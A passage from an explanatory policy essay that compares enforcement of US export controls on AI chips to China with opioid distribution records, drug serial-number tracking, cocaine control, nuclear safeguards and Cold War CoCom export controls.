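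The logbooks controlled the product they covered but not the supply of the drug. A chip registry could have the same problem if Chinese companies can replace smuggled chips with rented or Chinese-made ones. Some of that is already happening, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies are modifying gaming chips for AI work.

The substitutes are worse, though. CNAS noted in 2023 that Chinese chipmakers worked under greater constraints than foreign ones. A company can't replace Nvidia's best chips as easily as a methamphetamine producer can find another chemical supplier. A chip shortage could therefore last much longer than four months if officials cut off supply at its source. So far the United States has mostly arrested smugglers, while Nvidia keeps selling to their likely suppliers.

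### What the records of opioid sales revealed

Prescription opioids resemble AI chips more than cocaine does, because both start as lawful products from a few companies. The United States also had a central record of where wholesale opioid shipments went, but BIS still has no such record for chips.

Anyone who makes, distributes or dispenses controlled medicines must register with the DEA. Manufacturers and distributors report the buyer, drug and quantity for each sale of certain drugs, including opioids, to the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). They must also look for suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones, and report them to the DEA. The DEA also sets an annual limit on how much of each drug manufacturers may produce. An equivalent system for chips would let BIS approve Nvidia's total output and see every sale down to the reseller.

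Much of the ARCOS data became public in 2019, after two news organizations went to court for it. The records showed that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills across the country from 2006 through 2012, with six companies distributing about three-quarters of them. Earlier records from West Virginia had shown nearly nine million hydrocodone pills going to one pharmacy in Kermit, a town of about 400 people, in two years. That is roughly 11,000 pills a year per resident, so anyone who compared the shipments with the town's population could have spotted the problem.

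The DEA and the companies failed to act on the records, so the records didn't prevent the crisis. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond to the growing abuse of opioids. Between 2002 and 2013, the agency had let the production limit for oxycodone rise by about 400%. Distributors had little reason to turn away good customers. McKesson, one of the largest, filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado from 2008 to 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious. In 2017, it agreed to pay $150 million to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders at pharmacies across the country.

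The companies also lacked information that the DEA had. If five distributors each sent a pharmacy a reasonable number of pills, none of them could see that the total was unreasonable. The DEA could see the total, but it didn't start giving distributors a way to check how many others supplied the same customer until 2018. Chip distributors are in the same position now, since a reseller can split a large order among several of them.

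ARCOS also didn't follow a bottle after it reached the pharmacy, and doctors had prescribed many of the pills. When pills became harder to get, many users turned to heroin and then to illegally made fentanyl, and overdose deaths kept rising. ARCOS had no record of that fentanyl because no licensed company reported selling it.

Still, controlling distributors sometimes worked. DEA (2021) says the agency put a "chokehold" on rogue internet pharmacies by cutting off their supply. Nvidia did roughly the same to Megaspeed in June 2025 when it put the company on its no-sell list, although other sellers were still free to supply it.

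Serial numbers came later, with the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013. It requires most packages of prescription medicine to carry a unique number, in a barcode that also contains the batch and expiration date. Manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies must exchange electronic records as each package changes hands. Congress phased the system in over ten years, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then gave small pharmacies until November 2026 to comply fully. There is no central database; the companies keep the records and hand them over when investigators ask.

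The law is aimed mainly at counterfeit and stolen medicine. It could not have stopped the earlier flood of opioids, since most of those pills were genuine and went to licensed pharmacies. But its design would suit chips quite well. Nvidia and the server builders already keep most of the necessary records, and a similar law would extend the chain of records through the resellers, where reliable records now end. A chip is also easier to check than a pill, because it still exists years after the last sale and an inspector can verify its identity by switching it on.

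To run the equivalent of the calculation that would have exposed the Kermit pharmacy, BIS would compare the servers each company has bought with the electricity available at its data centers. The opioid crisis shows that it would also need staff to review the totals and a willingness to stop profitable sales.

### Where chips and drugs differ

The table compares the features that determine where enforcement can do the most good.

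| | Cocaine | Prescription opioids | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Many farmers and small laboratories | A few licensed companies | One dominant designer and a few rivals |
| Final buyers | Millions of people | Millions of people | Companies, universities and state bodies |
| Useful life | One use | One use | Several years |
| Effect of age | Little | Pills expire | Newer chips overtake old ones |
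| Needs after sale | None | None | Power, cooling, software and repairs |
| Buyer's government | Punishes the trade | Punishes illegal sales | Doesn't enforce the American ban |

The biggest difference is the number of producers. In the mid-2000s, more than two million people in Afghanistan alone grew or harvested opium poppies. Growing and refining cocaine accounts for about 1% of its retail price, and when one country reduces production, farmers in another can usually replace it. Nvidia, by contrast, knows its direct customers and can refuse to supply them. But it earns money on chips that are later diverted, as opioid makers did on diverted pills, so the government can't rely on its goodwill.

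Smuggled chips also have far fewer final buyers than drugs do. A buyer of 5,000 chips needs a building, engineers and a lot of money, and it may leave traces in contracts or loan documents. If these buyers were in the United States, police would find them much easier to investigate than street dealers. But most are in China, where the United States can blacklist them but can't search their offices.

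Chips last for years, so enforcement against them works slowly. If police halve the supply of cocaine for a year, users consume roughly half as much that year. Halving the flow of smuggled chips in 2025 would have kept about 240,000 H100-equivalents out of China, on Epoch AI's median estimate. That is only about 13% of the AI computing power China had at the end of the year, because China would still have had the chips that had already arrived. But stopping a chip at a port keeps anyone in China from using it for the next five years.

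This problem should gradually ease somewhat, because each new generation of chips makes the old ones less useful for training the best models. The tripling of A100 server prices suggests that this takes longer when buyers can't get anything better. Discarded American chips also become more attractive to smugglers when old chips hold their value. A data center that retires thousands of A100s needs buyers for them, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, recommends verifying that chips declared broken or obsolete really go out of service.

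Unlike drugs, AI chips also depend on electricity and technical support. A large cluster draws so much power that it is hard to hide. Ali (2025), in *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China*, quotes Nvidia as saying that running restricted products without its software updates is "a non-starter". The repair trade in Shenzhen was still brisk, and GamersNexus found independent shops there that salvage parts from dead boards. A lack of official support therefore raises costs but doesn't make smuggled chips useless.

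Finally, governments usually agree that heroin is bad, but the Chinese government doesn't see H100s that way, and many of the institutions buying restricted chips have ties to it. In Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026), Leland Miller, of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributes the smuggling to "enormous desperation" for advanced chips in China's tech industry. Beijing's support is limited, since it also wants companies to buy Chinese chips. Its customs freeze may have raised black market prices as much as American prosecutors have.

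### Uranium and Cold War computers

Several writers prefer to compare AI chips with nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy* says governments should treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", with licenses that identify each chip, reports of every resale, inspections and tamper-evident cameras. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers how to detect secret chip production and the diversion of chips from declared data centers or from facilities meant to destroy them. CNAS points to the precedent of Iran and North Korea, which built their nuclear programs by smuggling goods with civilian uses.

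Uranium tracking is a good model for keeping records of chips, because inspectors compare what a site should have with what is there. But the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as little as eight kilograms of plutonium as significant, since that could be enough for a bomb. A shipment of eight chips poses no such danger, so chip inspectors can tolerate small losses and rely on random samples. Nuclear inspectors also enter a country under an agreement with its government, and China has made no such agreement about chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* expresses the hope that China would guard its own chips to keep them from terrorists, which is a different goal from keeping American chips out of China.

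Cold War export controls resemble chip enforcement more closely than drug enforcement does. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. As with chips today, the goods were lawful, the buyers were backed by a powerful state, and some sellers lied about what they were shipping. The best-known case was in the early 1980s, when Japan's Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The scheme came to light after an employee of a Japanese trading company reported it.

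Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controlling hardware was a workable strategy in the past, but argues that AI has outgrown it. Yet Chinese buyers are paying more than ever for the hardware on the black market, which suggests that it still matters to them. CSIS thinks the US government has forgotten how useful intelligence agencies were in enforcing Cold War export controls. Declassified documents show that the CIA was deeply involved and got solid results, but those capabilities have since withered. Intelligence agencies could help most once smuggled chips reach China, where BIS can't send an inspector.

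CoCom also had the advantage that its members agreed on a common list of restricted goods and enforced it under their own laws. Japan, for example, could prosecute people at Toshiba Machine for breaking Japanese export rules. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral controls, so it can charge someone over a server only if it finds that they lied.
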